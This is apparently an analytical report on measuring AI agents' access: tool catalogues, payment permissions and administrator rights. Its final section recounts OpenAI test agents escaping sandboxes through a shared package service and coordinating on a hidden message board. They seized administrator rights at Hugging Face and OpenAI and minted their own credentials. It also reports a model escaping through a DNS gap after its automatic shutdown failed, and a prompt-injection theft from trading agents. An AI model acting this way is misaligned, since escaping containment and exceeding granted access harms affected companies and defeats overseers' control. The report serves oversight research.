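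### What an install leaves out

Download counts show how often computers fetch a server's code, but not whether an agent ever calls the server. Automated tests that start on a fresh virtual machine each time may download the same server thousands of times. A developer who installs a server once and has an agent use it every day for a year adds a single download. Servers that companies host themselves need no download, so they are missing from the counts.

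Stein also had to assume that each install means one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 1,000 people install a browser server with 30 tools, 20 of which take actions, and 10,000 people install a server with a single search tool. This method counts 30,000 uses from the browser server and 10,000 from the search server, so action tools make up half of all counted use, even though only one install in eleven is of a server that can take actions. If the browser server's developer then split "click" into separate tools for single, double and right clicks, the action share would rise even if people used the server exactly as before.

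*MCP In Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the 2,874 servers it examined let agents both read and write. Somebody who installs one of these servers only to look things up still adds to the action share. The rise from 27 to 65 percent is therefore good evidence that people were installing software that *could* act, but weak evidence about how often agents acted.

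Thirteen servers account for 79 percent of the NPM downloads, so a change in how a few companies package their software could be mistaken for a change in how the world uses agents. As a check, Stein compared the downloads with counts of use on Smithery, which include hosted servers. Software and IT tools made up 90 percent of downloads but about 80 percent of use on Smithery, so downloads seem to overstate developers' share somewhat.

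Private tools are a more serious gap. A bank that builds a server to let agents move money between its own accounts has no reason to put it on GitHub. Public tools give a lower bound on what agents can do, as Stein says. Private tools probably include much of the access that matters most for control.

### What people do with general-purpose tools

An agent could use a browser tool to read the news or to change the settings of a power company's network, depending on which passwords it has. No catalogue of tools lists those passwords, so even a complete catalogue becomes less informative as people move from narrow tools to general ones.

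Stein suggests tracking skills instead, since these saved instructions describe the job an agent is supposed to do with its general tools. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) started from 3.8 million skill files published on GitHub by July 2026. They could retrieve the contents of about half, and had about 888,000 left after removing duplicates, very short descriptions and anything unrelated to work. They then measured how closely the descriptions resembled the tasks of different occupations.

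Among occupations that usually require at least a master's degree, the skills matched the better-paid ones less closely. This may be because people keep the most responsible work for themselves, but senior lawyers and doctors may also be less likely to publish files on GitHub. A skill file is evidence that somebody wanted an agent to do a job, but like a tool, it doesn't show that the agent got the access or that anybody ran it.

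### Rating the stakes

Stein also tried to measure how much harm a bad action could do. The study matched each tool to the most similar task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to the occupations that include that task. O\*NET surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money, and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Stein called scores under 50 low stakes, 50 to 75 medium and over 75 high.

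Most action tools were for medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. The high-stakes tools included those for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and producing legal documents. Even in high-stakes occupations, tools usually handled the less serious tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

Finance was the exception, with more action tools than its stakes would predict, including some that could make payments. However, an occupation's stakes score explains only about 3 percent of the variation in how many tools it has, so many occupations will have far more or far fewer than predicted. The large number of financial tools still deserves attention because a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

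A bigger problem is that the score depends on the occupation rather than the action. Restarting a hobbyist's website and deleting a hospital's backups are both systems administration, so both could count as medium stakes. The finding that most tools are medium-stakes is therefore not very reassuring, because that group would include many administrator rights over critical systems. A better rating would account for which system the tool can change, whether anyone can undo the change, and how many people depend on the system.

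### Larger catalogues with different rules

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, covers a much larger collection of 696,291 tools, gathered in May 2026 from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories. Cohere had a language model judge whether each tool could carry out the most similar O\*NET task from start to finish. About 18,000 tools (2.6 percent) passed, and 419 of 923 occupations had no tool that passed.

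This is consistent with Stein's findings, because Stein assigned nearly every tool to an area of work, while Cohere's test excludes any tool that handles one step of a job that a person still coordinates. Both collections consist largely of software tools.

Cohere calls the 2.6 percent a floor, because the private tools it can't see probably include many that run whole office processes. That may be right, but it assumes the language model didn't wrongly pass tools that do only part of a task. The human check Cohere describes covers how it grouped the tools that failed, not the tools that passed.

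Cohere's test has the wrong cut-off for tracking permissions. Deleting a backup is one small step in an administrator's job, so a tool that did only that would fail the test, but it could still do enormous damage. Some tools that fail also matter because they exist to run other agents, for instance by registering them or managing their identities. Cohere found a substantial share of such tools, and an agent that has them may be able to grant access as well as use it.

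Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a census of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. They requested a list of tools from each of the 9,234 servers that had a remote address, without running any of the tools. About half the servers responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. A single publisher supplied 45 percent of those. When that publisher joined, its tools alone would have raised the total by 82 percent, which anyone tracking only the total might have mistaken for growth across many publishers.

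The census also comes close to measuring the share of irreversible actions, because MCP lets publishers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Only 3.1 percent of tools were labeled destructive, but the labels are optional and nobody enforces them, and outside the dominant publisher's collection 47 percent of tools had no labels. Among tools that could write and whose publishers had said whether they were destructive, about a quarter were labeled destructive. If registries required the label, outsiders could easily track this share every month, although some publishers would surely mislabel their tools.

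Public settings files give more direct evidence of what individual agents can reach, because developers use them to list the servers an agent should connect to. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,200 entries from such files and traced 5,975 of them to known servers. Because one file can list several servers, researchers could count how many projects give an agent both a browser, through which it may encounter malicious instructions, and a database that it can change. However, an agent may not have used the servers listed for it, and Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet tested how accurate their matches are.

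| Source | Data up to | Where the servers came from | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February 2026 | GitHub and Smithery | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Cohere | May 2026 | Seven directories | 123,069 | 696,291 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Directories, code stores and code search | 78,302 candidates | 284,845 records, with some tools recorded twice |
| Trofimov and Novikov | July 2026 | Official registry, remote servers that answered | 4,838 | 98,291 |

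The counts in this table differ because the teams searched in different places and excluded different things. If the table were read as a time series, the number of tools would appear to almost quadruple in three months and then fall by six-sevenths in the next two. To measure growth, one team would have to repeat the same search with the same filters, and nobody has yet done that with the largest collection.

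### Calls that agents actually made

Companies that host their own MCP servers can count calls directly. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, reported in August 2026 that its server handled over five million tool calls each working day. Nearly a third of them, or roughly 1.6 million a day, wrote data, for example by creating a work item or changing its status.

A third is about half of Stein's 65 percent, but the two figures measure different things. An agent usually has to read before it can make a sensible change. If it reads two documents and then updates a ticket, a third of its calls are writes, even though the task ended in an action. The share of tasks that include at least one write would better show how often agents act, and Atlassian could calculate it.

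Atlassian's figure is better evidence that agents are acting than any download count, but it comes from one company's promotional post, which gives no earlier value for comparison. It also covers a system where mistakes tend to do little harm, since a wrong status on a work item is a nuisance that staff can usually correct. The server applies the permissions customers have already set, so the risk depends on what those customers let their users do.

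*MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives a rough series of calls for OpenAI, in which MCP tool calls through the company's products in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The number of Codex users grew a little over fivefold between January and June, which would explain only a small part of that increase. Each user's agents may have been making many more calls, or OpenAI may have moved more of its connections to MCP. The figure doesn't separate calls that read data from calls that write it, so it doesn't show whether agents were changing more things or mainly looking more things up.

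### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index, compiled by academics from several universities, describes the agents themselves, which catalogues of tools leave out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers chose the agents from 95 candidates and relied on public documents and corrections from the developers. They did not test the agents.

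They graded autonomy on the five-level scale that runs from the user as operator to the user as observer:

| Kind of agent | Number | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while a customer designs them | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same business agents once they are running | 13 | 3 to 5 |

The browser agents' high rating fits some of them better than others. Users have little chance to intervene between sending Perplexity's Comet a request and Comet finishing it, but OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas ranges from level 2 to level 4. Business agents can be harder to notice at work, because a new email or a database change can trigger one when nobody is there.

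Some of the recorded facts help show how quickly people could regain control of agents. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented way to stop four others that work autonomously, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individually. Almost all the agents run on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, so their failures may not be independent.

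Outsiders would also struggle to count these agents from their web traffic. Six of the 30 identify themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from.

The most quoted finding, from the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, is that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Evaluating the underlying model isn't enough, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it can use a company's email account with no approval step.

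This count covers only what companies disclose, and the other nine may have done tests that they kept private. But customers can't use unpublished tests to judge whether an agent is safe to leave alone. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. The count is almost a year old, and some of these products have changed a great deal since.

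### Why the two editions do not form a trend

The first edition of the index, which covered 2024, described 67 systems. The count fell to 30 because the compilers chose to study fewer products in more depth and changed the rules for inclusion. The number of agents in the world was clearly growing.

Those rules changed the kind of agent in the sample. Of the 67 systems in the first edition, about three-quarters specialised in software engineering or operating computers, and about a quarter did not come from companies. The second edition included only finished products for general use that had either a prominent developer or a large audience. It excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. If a larger share of agents in the second edition had published safety tests, that might only be because big companies publish more than university groups do.

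The questions also changed between editions. Nine stayed the same, and the compilers adapted 16 others from earlier questions, added 16 new ones and dropped eight.

The AI Agent Index nevertheless says that releases are accelerating and that autonomy levels are "rising in parallel". It notes that 24 of the 30 agents first appeared or received major new features in 2024 or 2025. Any list of popular software drawn up at the end of 2025 would lean towards recent products, because older ones that failed have dropped out. The sample also included only agents that could reach at least level 2, so it would miss a wave of new agents that did very little on their own. Autonomy probably did rise in those years, as other evidence suggests, but a sample taken at one time from surviving products is a poor way to show it.

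A third edition could start a consistent time series if its compilers scored the same 30 agents again on the same questions and recorded which products had disappeared. They could then add newer agents as a separate group. Together, these results would show whether developers had raised the autonomy of existing products or whether more autonomous products had replaced them.

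## Agents' access to money

Stein found a surprisingly large number of financial tools. Money should be easier to track than most permissions, since a spending limit is already a number. An agent that can pay can also rent computers or hire people, so its budget affects what it can do as well as its owner's finances. Companies publish many figures on agents' payments, but nearly all count payments already made, and very few show how much an agent was allowed to spend.

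### Five ways to pay

The simplest way to let an agent spend money is to give it a browser with its owner's card saved. The purchase looks like any other to the shop, and the only spending limit is the one the bank set for the owner. A tokenised card gives more control. It is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions, such as at one shop or up to a fixed amount. *AI Agent Payment Infrastructure Race Heats Up* (2026), from Cobo, a company that sells agent wallets, describes two new cards for agents, one from the software firm Alchemy that works on Visa's network and a virtual one from the payment company Stripe.

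A signed mandate is a digital document in which the user states what the agent may buy. The shop and the payment company check each purchase against it. With a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent signs transfers itself, often through a protocol called x402. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, describes how such a payment works. The agent requests something from a website, the website replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, and no person reviews it. A brokerage account lets an agent buy and sell shares or currencies.

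| Way to pay | Who sets the limit | Who confirms | Getting the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card saved in a browser | The bank, for the person and not for the agent | The user, if the agent's settings or the bank require it | Refund or card dispute |
| Tokenised card | The card's owner or issuer | Varies by product | Refund or card dispute |
| Signed mandate | The user | The user, for each purchase or once for a set of conditions | Depends on the card or wallet that pays |
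| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever fills the wallet, unless its software adds a limit | Often nobody | Only if the recipient returns it |
| Brokerage account | The broker, and the money in the account | Varies by product | The agent can trade back, but at the new price |

Card disputes may protect people less when an agent makes the purchase. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* notes that dispute rules are designed for a single, clear order placed at human speed. If an agent buys the wrong thing, it isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's developer or the shop should bear the loss.

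### One purchase under a mandate

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard and PayPal. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and released a version that supports payments with no person present.

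The worked example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a pair of gold trainers that cost $199.

1. The user tells the agent which trainers to buy. The agent drafts two mandates. One is for the shop and names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The other is for the company that holds the user's card details, and sets a maximum of $200.
2. A separate screen shows the user the terms, and the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary software has to run this screen, so a confused or hijacked language model can't control what it displays. The approval lasts an hour and works only with this agent's digital key.
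3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs an offer to sell the trainers for $199.
4. The agent signs the payment with its own key. In the example this happens 13 seconds after the user's approval.
5. The card company checks that the price and the shop fit the mandate, then issues a credential for this payment.
6. The shop checks the cart against its own mandate and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

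When a user asks an agent to buy any trainers under $200, a mandate can record that limit. If the agent misreads a price and tries to pay $900, the card company's software will refuse the payment. The mandate does little to prevent a poor choice within its terms, such as a bad pair of shoes for $180. A shop that is unsure whether an order meets the terms can ask the user to confirm it.

Repeat payments need more care because AP2 has separate optional settings for letting an agent reuse a mandate and for setting a total budget. If a mandate had a $200 per-payment cap, reuse on demand and no budget, an agent that paid once a minute could spend $12,000 in an hour. The documentation also defines the payment cap in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the cap as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.

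AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker but makes it responsible for not using one approval for several different purchases. A card company that also treated the agent as a potential attacker would keep its own count of the purchases made under each approval.

### From 47 payment servers to 1,578

Stein counted 47 public MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A language model graded every server on a scale of payment autonomy:

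| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments |
| 1 | Show information, such as past invoices |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example by moving cryptocurrency |

Six people checked a sample and agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, so individual grades are only moderately reliable. Stein describes the 1,578 servers in one place as servers that can execute payments and in another as servers with any payment tools, which could include level 1, so it is unclear how many can complete a payment.

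The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same months. Payments therefore don't seem to have taken a growing share of what developers published.

The scale measures how directly a tool gives an agent access to money, not whether the agent can act without human approval. A user can require an agent to ask before every transfer through a level 4 server, or let it make payments through a level 3 server without asking. Stein's instructions to the grading model include a server that controls a whole computer, and score it 0 because payments are not its focus. An agent with that server and a browser with a saved card could buy things in most online shops, but the series would not capture that access.

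Stein found a notable concentration in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. One of the example servers requires the private key to the user's wallet, so installing it gives the agent access to everything in the wallet. The count is the same whether the wallet holds $20 or $2 million.

### Why the Bank of England is interested

The tool study is part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which is responsible for the stability of the British financial system. Stein describes the danger of an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money at the same time. This would concern a central bank far more than one agent's mistaken purchase.

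Suppose 100,000 customers of one bank each let an agent move up to £5,000 of savings to wherever the interest rate is highest. Each permission is modest, but if the agents run on the same model and react the same way to a false report that the bank is in trouble, they could withdraw £500 million within minutes, perhaps before any customer has read the report. Stein says such risks are still mostly theoretical.

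Public tools can give a regulator early notice. A server for the wallet of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official server. Surveys of financial firms would have picked it up months or years later. But regulators can require the firms they supervise to answer survey questions, even about private tools, so Stein recommends using the public catalogue to decide what to ask.

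For a later stage, the study proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated those transactions are in particular markets or hours, and how closely agents' actions correlate. Data on correlation is the hardest to collect but matters most, because 10,000 agents that can each spend $100 could together spend $1 million if they acted at the same time.

### What blockchain records show about x402

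Anyone can read the x402 payments on a public blockchain, so several firms have added them up. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cited the investment firm Keyrock's total in a July article. Visa's total, made with the data firm Artemis, excludes payments that looked like tests or fakes.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, quoted by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
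| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge, before filtering | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

The averages are calculated from the totals. Visa's article gives the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", which can't be right if its totals are correct. Keyrock's value is almost five times Visa's for nearly the same period, probably largely because the two firms filtered their data differently.

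Much of the activity is wash trading, in which people pay themselves or send money in circles to make a service look busy. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis's filter flagged an average of 64 percent of x402 payments between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million with $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after removing wash trades. The firm invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it had little reason to understate the number.

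Even a genuine payment may not come from an agent, because a simple scheduled script leaves the same record. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The loose test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Hodge attributed 0.6 percent of the remaining money to agents under the strict test and 7.5 percent under the loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over sixteen months.

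The true figure could be higher because, as Hodge acknowledges, an agent that always buys one service at one price would fail both tests. The one-dollar condition is a bigger problem for tracking permissions. Both tests would exclude an agent that regularly sent $10,000, even though it would be far more important than one that paid 20 cents for a weather report.

The trend in x402 payments is also unclear. In February, Hoang's *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (2026) reported that the payments had fallen by over 90 percent. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, their number had recovered to 2.89 million by May, but their filtered value was 77 percent below its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million. KPMG's *The next era of payments* lists 161 million payments under the heading "February 2026". That must be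 a running total, since it is about four-fifths of all the payments Hodge counted up to September.

Stripe's newer Machine Payments Protocol, built with the blockchain company Tempo, is smaller still. Visa counted about 115,000 payments worth $25,000 in the protocol's first weeks. Visa's article has no comparable figure for purchases that agents make with ordinary cards, and no central bank appears to publish one. Card companies could count such purchases if agents identified themselves as agents. AP2 lets a shop attach a signal that an agent was involved, but a browser agent using a saved card sends no such signal.

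### Limits in live products

The largest count of agent payments comes from China. Alipay announced that AI Pay, which lets people pay by talking to an agent, had handled over 120 million payments in one week of February 2026. Web in Travel's *Ant Group’s Alipay AI Pay and AI Health App AQ surpass 100M* (2026) dates the week to 5–11 February, during a holiday boom in orders for things like bubble tea and cinema tickets. Electronic Payments International reported that the total since launch had reached 300 million by May, so that week made up about 40 percent of it. 财经网's *支付宝 AI 支付获全球支付创新大奖* (2026) still gave 300 million in September. That figure was probably out of date, although it could also mean that people had almost stopped using the service.

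These payments are weak evidence of what agents may do alone, because a person approves them. According to *AI重构大消费｜AI支付，从“我来付”到“帮我付”* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, Alipay's users link their account by hand the first time and then prove their identity at payment with their face, a fingerprint or a password. The agent chooses the tea and fills in the order, but it cannot spend any money without approval, however many payments it handles.

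Tencent was even more cautious when it launched a WeChat Pay card for agents on 17 June 2026. The user moves money onto the card, separate from their main balance, and can set a limit. Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 18)* (2026) describes the first use, in which Tencent's own desktop agent, WorkBuddy, finds restaurant deals and starts the payment, and the user confirms each payment. If that confirmation failed, for instance because a user tapped "yes" out of habit, the user could lose no more than the money on the card.

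Tencent later opened the card to two other agent platforms, OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness, and to more than 700 paid services. TechNode reports that each payment still needs a final tap on a phone. Agents can therefore spend money in more places, but with no more autonomy than before. A tracker that counted only connected agents would show growing access, while one that measured only spending without human approval would show no change.

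Users may not keep confirming every payment an agent makes, because confirmation costs too much for small sums. CryptoSlate values a person's time at $25 an hour, so each confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents. That is a small addition to the price of a cup of tea, but three to ten times the price of a one-cent data request. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* already advertises a system in which agents make small payments in the background, within budgets that users approve.

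Such payments are also hard to monitor. Hodge points out that they are too small to trigger value-based alarms and too numerous for count-based alarms to work, so controls designed for human spending don't suit them.

Yang Tao, a Chinese finance researcher, told 北京商报 that current payment authorisations cover only the maximum amount and the billing period. Agents also need limits on the kind of goods, the sellers and the time window, and the user should be able to withdraw permission. AP2's mandates can express most of this, but most payment systems can't. Yang also said that payment systems have no common way to identify agents or link those that work for the same person. Someone could give five agents on five services $1,000 each, and no single company would see that $5,000 was at risk.

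Alipay started to offer its own users a fuller view in May, when it launched an "AI Wallet" for managing agents' payments. TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) reports plans for an agent to help manage them. An agent that supervises other agents' spending could catch mistakes that a busy person would miss, but like the classifier in auto mode, it could make the same mistake for many users at once.

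### Trading accounts

If a broker lets an agent place orders but not withdraw funds, a faulty agent can lose a lot of the owner's money but can't easily send it to anyone else. When the agent can trade with borrowed money, the account balance understates how much it controls. For example, if the broker allows positions of five times the deposit, an agent with $10,000 in the account can buy $50,000 of shares, and a 20 percent fall in their price would wipe out the deposit.

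There seems to be no public count of brokerage accounts open to agents, and other evidence on how many agents have them is thin. Stein found that a server for MetaTrader, software that retail traders use to place orders, was the most downloaded tool for high-stakes actions among those used mainly in one country. More than 80 percent of the downloads whose location was known came from Cyprus, where many online brokers have their offices. Brokers may have been testing the server, or traders there may have been using it, but it is impossible to tell from downloads whether any agent placed a trade with real money. The Anthropic study that scored cryptocurrency trading as highly autonomous had the same limitation.

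### The largest sum an agent can move unapproved

Nobody appears to publish this figure for any country, company or model. Most of the numbers above measure use rather than permission. If an agent is authorized to spend a million dollars and spends ten, it adds only ten dollars to the volume. Alipay's volume can also grow by millions of payments without any agent gaining the power to pay on its own. The count of payment servers measures only what tools exist. Alipay's count of 100 million users comes closer to measuring permission, since each user has linked an account, but these users have only let the agent propose payments. Permission can be measured directly by the limits on cards, the budgets in mandates and the balances in wallets that agents control.

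Thefts occasionally reveal how much money an agent is allowed to move. Stein cites reports from 2025 of an attack that used hidden instructions to take $47,000 from cryptocurrency trading agents, and of a hack that took $100,000 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum from AiXBT, an AI influencer. If the agents' own permissions were enough for those transfers, they could move at least that much with no effective check. The real limits may have been higher, because a thief doesn't always empty the account. The reports also cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how much a typical agent is allowed to move.

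Companies that check mandates could publish much better data with little extra work. A mandate that lets an agent pay on its own can contain a maximum, a budget and an expiry date, so a card company could report the number of active mandates, their distribution by size, and the largest one, without naming customers. The AP2 example identifies the agent by its key and doesn't name the model, so adding up the sums by model would also require matching keys to models.

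Outsiders wouldn't need anyone's permission to start estimating how much cryptocurrency agents can spend, because the blockchains that show x402 payments also show how much each paying wallet holds. An analyst could use Hodge's tests, without the one-dollar condition, to identify the wallets that probably belong to agents, and then publish their largest balances every month. Some of those wallets would belong to people running scripts, and some would have software limits that the balance doesn't show. The balances would still be a closer estimate of what agents can spend than the value of their purchases.

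## Agents' control of servers, networks and AI laboratories' own systems

Rights over a computer system have no natural unit of measurement, unlike a spending limit. An agent with an administrator's password can do whatever that administrator could, which might mean changing the colours on a club's website or deleting a hospital's backups. Much of the public evidence about agents with such rights comes from incident reports, and some of the most detailed describe AI companies' own systems.

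### What an administrator can do

An ordinary user can change some of a system's contents. An administrator can also change its settings, its users and usually its safeguards.

| System | What it holds | What an agent with administrator rights could do | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Rented computers, storage and networks | Start or delete computers, open private systems to the internet, create new access keys | Backups and logs in a separate account |
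| Production database | The live records that a service depends on | Delete or alter records, read private data, lock out other users | A recent backup that the agent can't reach |
| Code repository | A product's source code and its history | Change the code that customers will run, turn off required reviews | Copies elsewhere, and a separate check before each release |

Rights over one of these systems often lead to rights over another. At many companies, when somebody changes the main copy of the code, a separate program automatically builds the new version and installs it on the live servers, using its own cloud keys. An agent that can change that program's instructions can indirectly use those keys, so a permission listed as "may edit code" can amount to control of the live service.

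Quiet changes to a database can be harder to repair than its deletion, though deletion is the most obvious danger. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent changes customers' addresses for 31 days before anyone notices, no clean copy is left. Agents can also make an ordinary fault worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may make a wrong decision and then base further actions on it. For example, an agent might shut down an overloaded server, see the traffic overload the next one, and shut that down too.

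In power, water, telecoms and defence, a wrong command can have physical effects, and "uses AI agents" can cover very different permissions. A power company's agent might forecast demand from meter readings, draft a switching plan that a human operator carries out, or open and close the circuit breakers itself. The agent has direct control only in the last case, although the second comes close if operators stop checking the plans. An agent with rights only over the company's office computers also matters if those computers connect to the control room. A count of agents in critical infrastructure would need to separate these cases and record whether staff could run the system by hand.

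For any incident, a tracker of permissions needs to know what access the agent had, who granted it, and what stopped the agent.

### Eight weeks of unplanned access at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and then into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives enough dates and detail to compare the access OpenAI had granted its agents with the access they obtained.

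OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and let them run code and install software packages through an internal service. In many sandboxes, the agents had no internet access and no way to contact one another. But the package service could reach the internet to download software, and many agents shared it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
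| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over the service |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity takes the service down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents use keys that people had left exposed online to enter Hugging Face, and gain administrator-level access to several groups of its servers |
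| 13–19 July | Agents work their way to administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

A permission list would have recorded that these agents could run code and install packages, but their effective access came to include administrator rights at two companies. Nobody at Hugging Face had granted them any access. The agents also created administrator credentials for themselves. This shift from requesting access to issuing it is one of the seven changes that would bring a decisive opportunity closer.

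OpenAI's first response cut off the agents' access only temporarily. After 5 July, its security team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed with the same model and tasks, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet.

The alert came 54 days after the first unplanned internet access, but an internal team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of that activity. The time to notice should therefore be measured until somebody with the authority to stop the agents understands the problem. Measuring only until the first employee saw something odd would make this case look far better than it was.

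The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals gave limited protection because the others could carry on, and a single agent that found a way in could tell the rest. Many agents with narrow permissions can together gain more access than any of them could alone, even when nobody has set them up to work together.

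It is unclear how far this carries over to agents in ordinary companies, because the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software and had reduced the safeguards that its customers get. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the trouble came from agents that would not give up on a task they couldn't do honestly. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

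That is a large improvement for each run, but a hundredfold rise in the number of runs would cancel it. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this estimate after tuning its monitoring methods to the behaviour in the incident, so the estimate may make the monitoring look better than it is.

### A smaller escape in September

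On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment sent a question to an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It was trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

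| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI had granted | Running code and installing packages in a sandbox | Work on a training task in a restricted environment |
| What the agents reached | The internet, and administrator rights at two companies | An outside chatbot |
| From unplanned internet access to the alert that stopped it | 54 days, or 11 from when agents regained it | Under 15 minutes |
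| What stopped them | Staff, after a security alert | Staff, after an automatic shutdown failed |

OpenAI noticed the second case far sooner. But two incidents are too few to show a trend, and a message to an outside chatbot may be easier to recognise than a chain of steps through several systems.

In September, the delay came after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out rules for responding to alerts. For the most serious ones, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the September alert fell under that rule, the run lasted about two hours longer than it should have.

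### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. The delay comes from stored permission checks that take time to expire, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

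The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. OpenAI's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring surfaced a concern, and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm. The 35 seconds are about 1 percent of that hour. OpenAI has tried to remove the human delay for one kind of event by having its monitoring automatically stop a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The September failure is a reason to test this automatic stop regularly under realistic conditions.

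A large group of agents can take many actions in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem. If each took ten actions a minute, they would take about 58,000 more actions in that time.

Even after the model is stopped, a program it left behind can keep running, and a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. In July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and collected credentials there. A complete halt time would include the time taken to end such programs and cancel stolen keys. On outside systems, that would depend on how fast another company responds.

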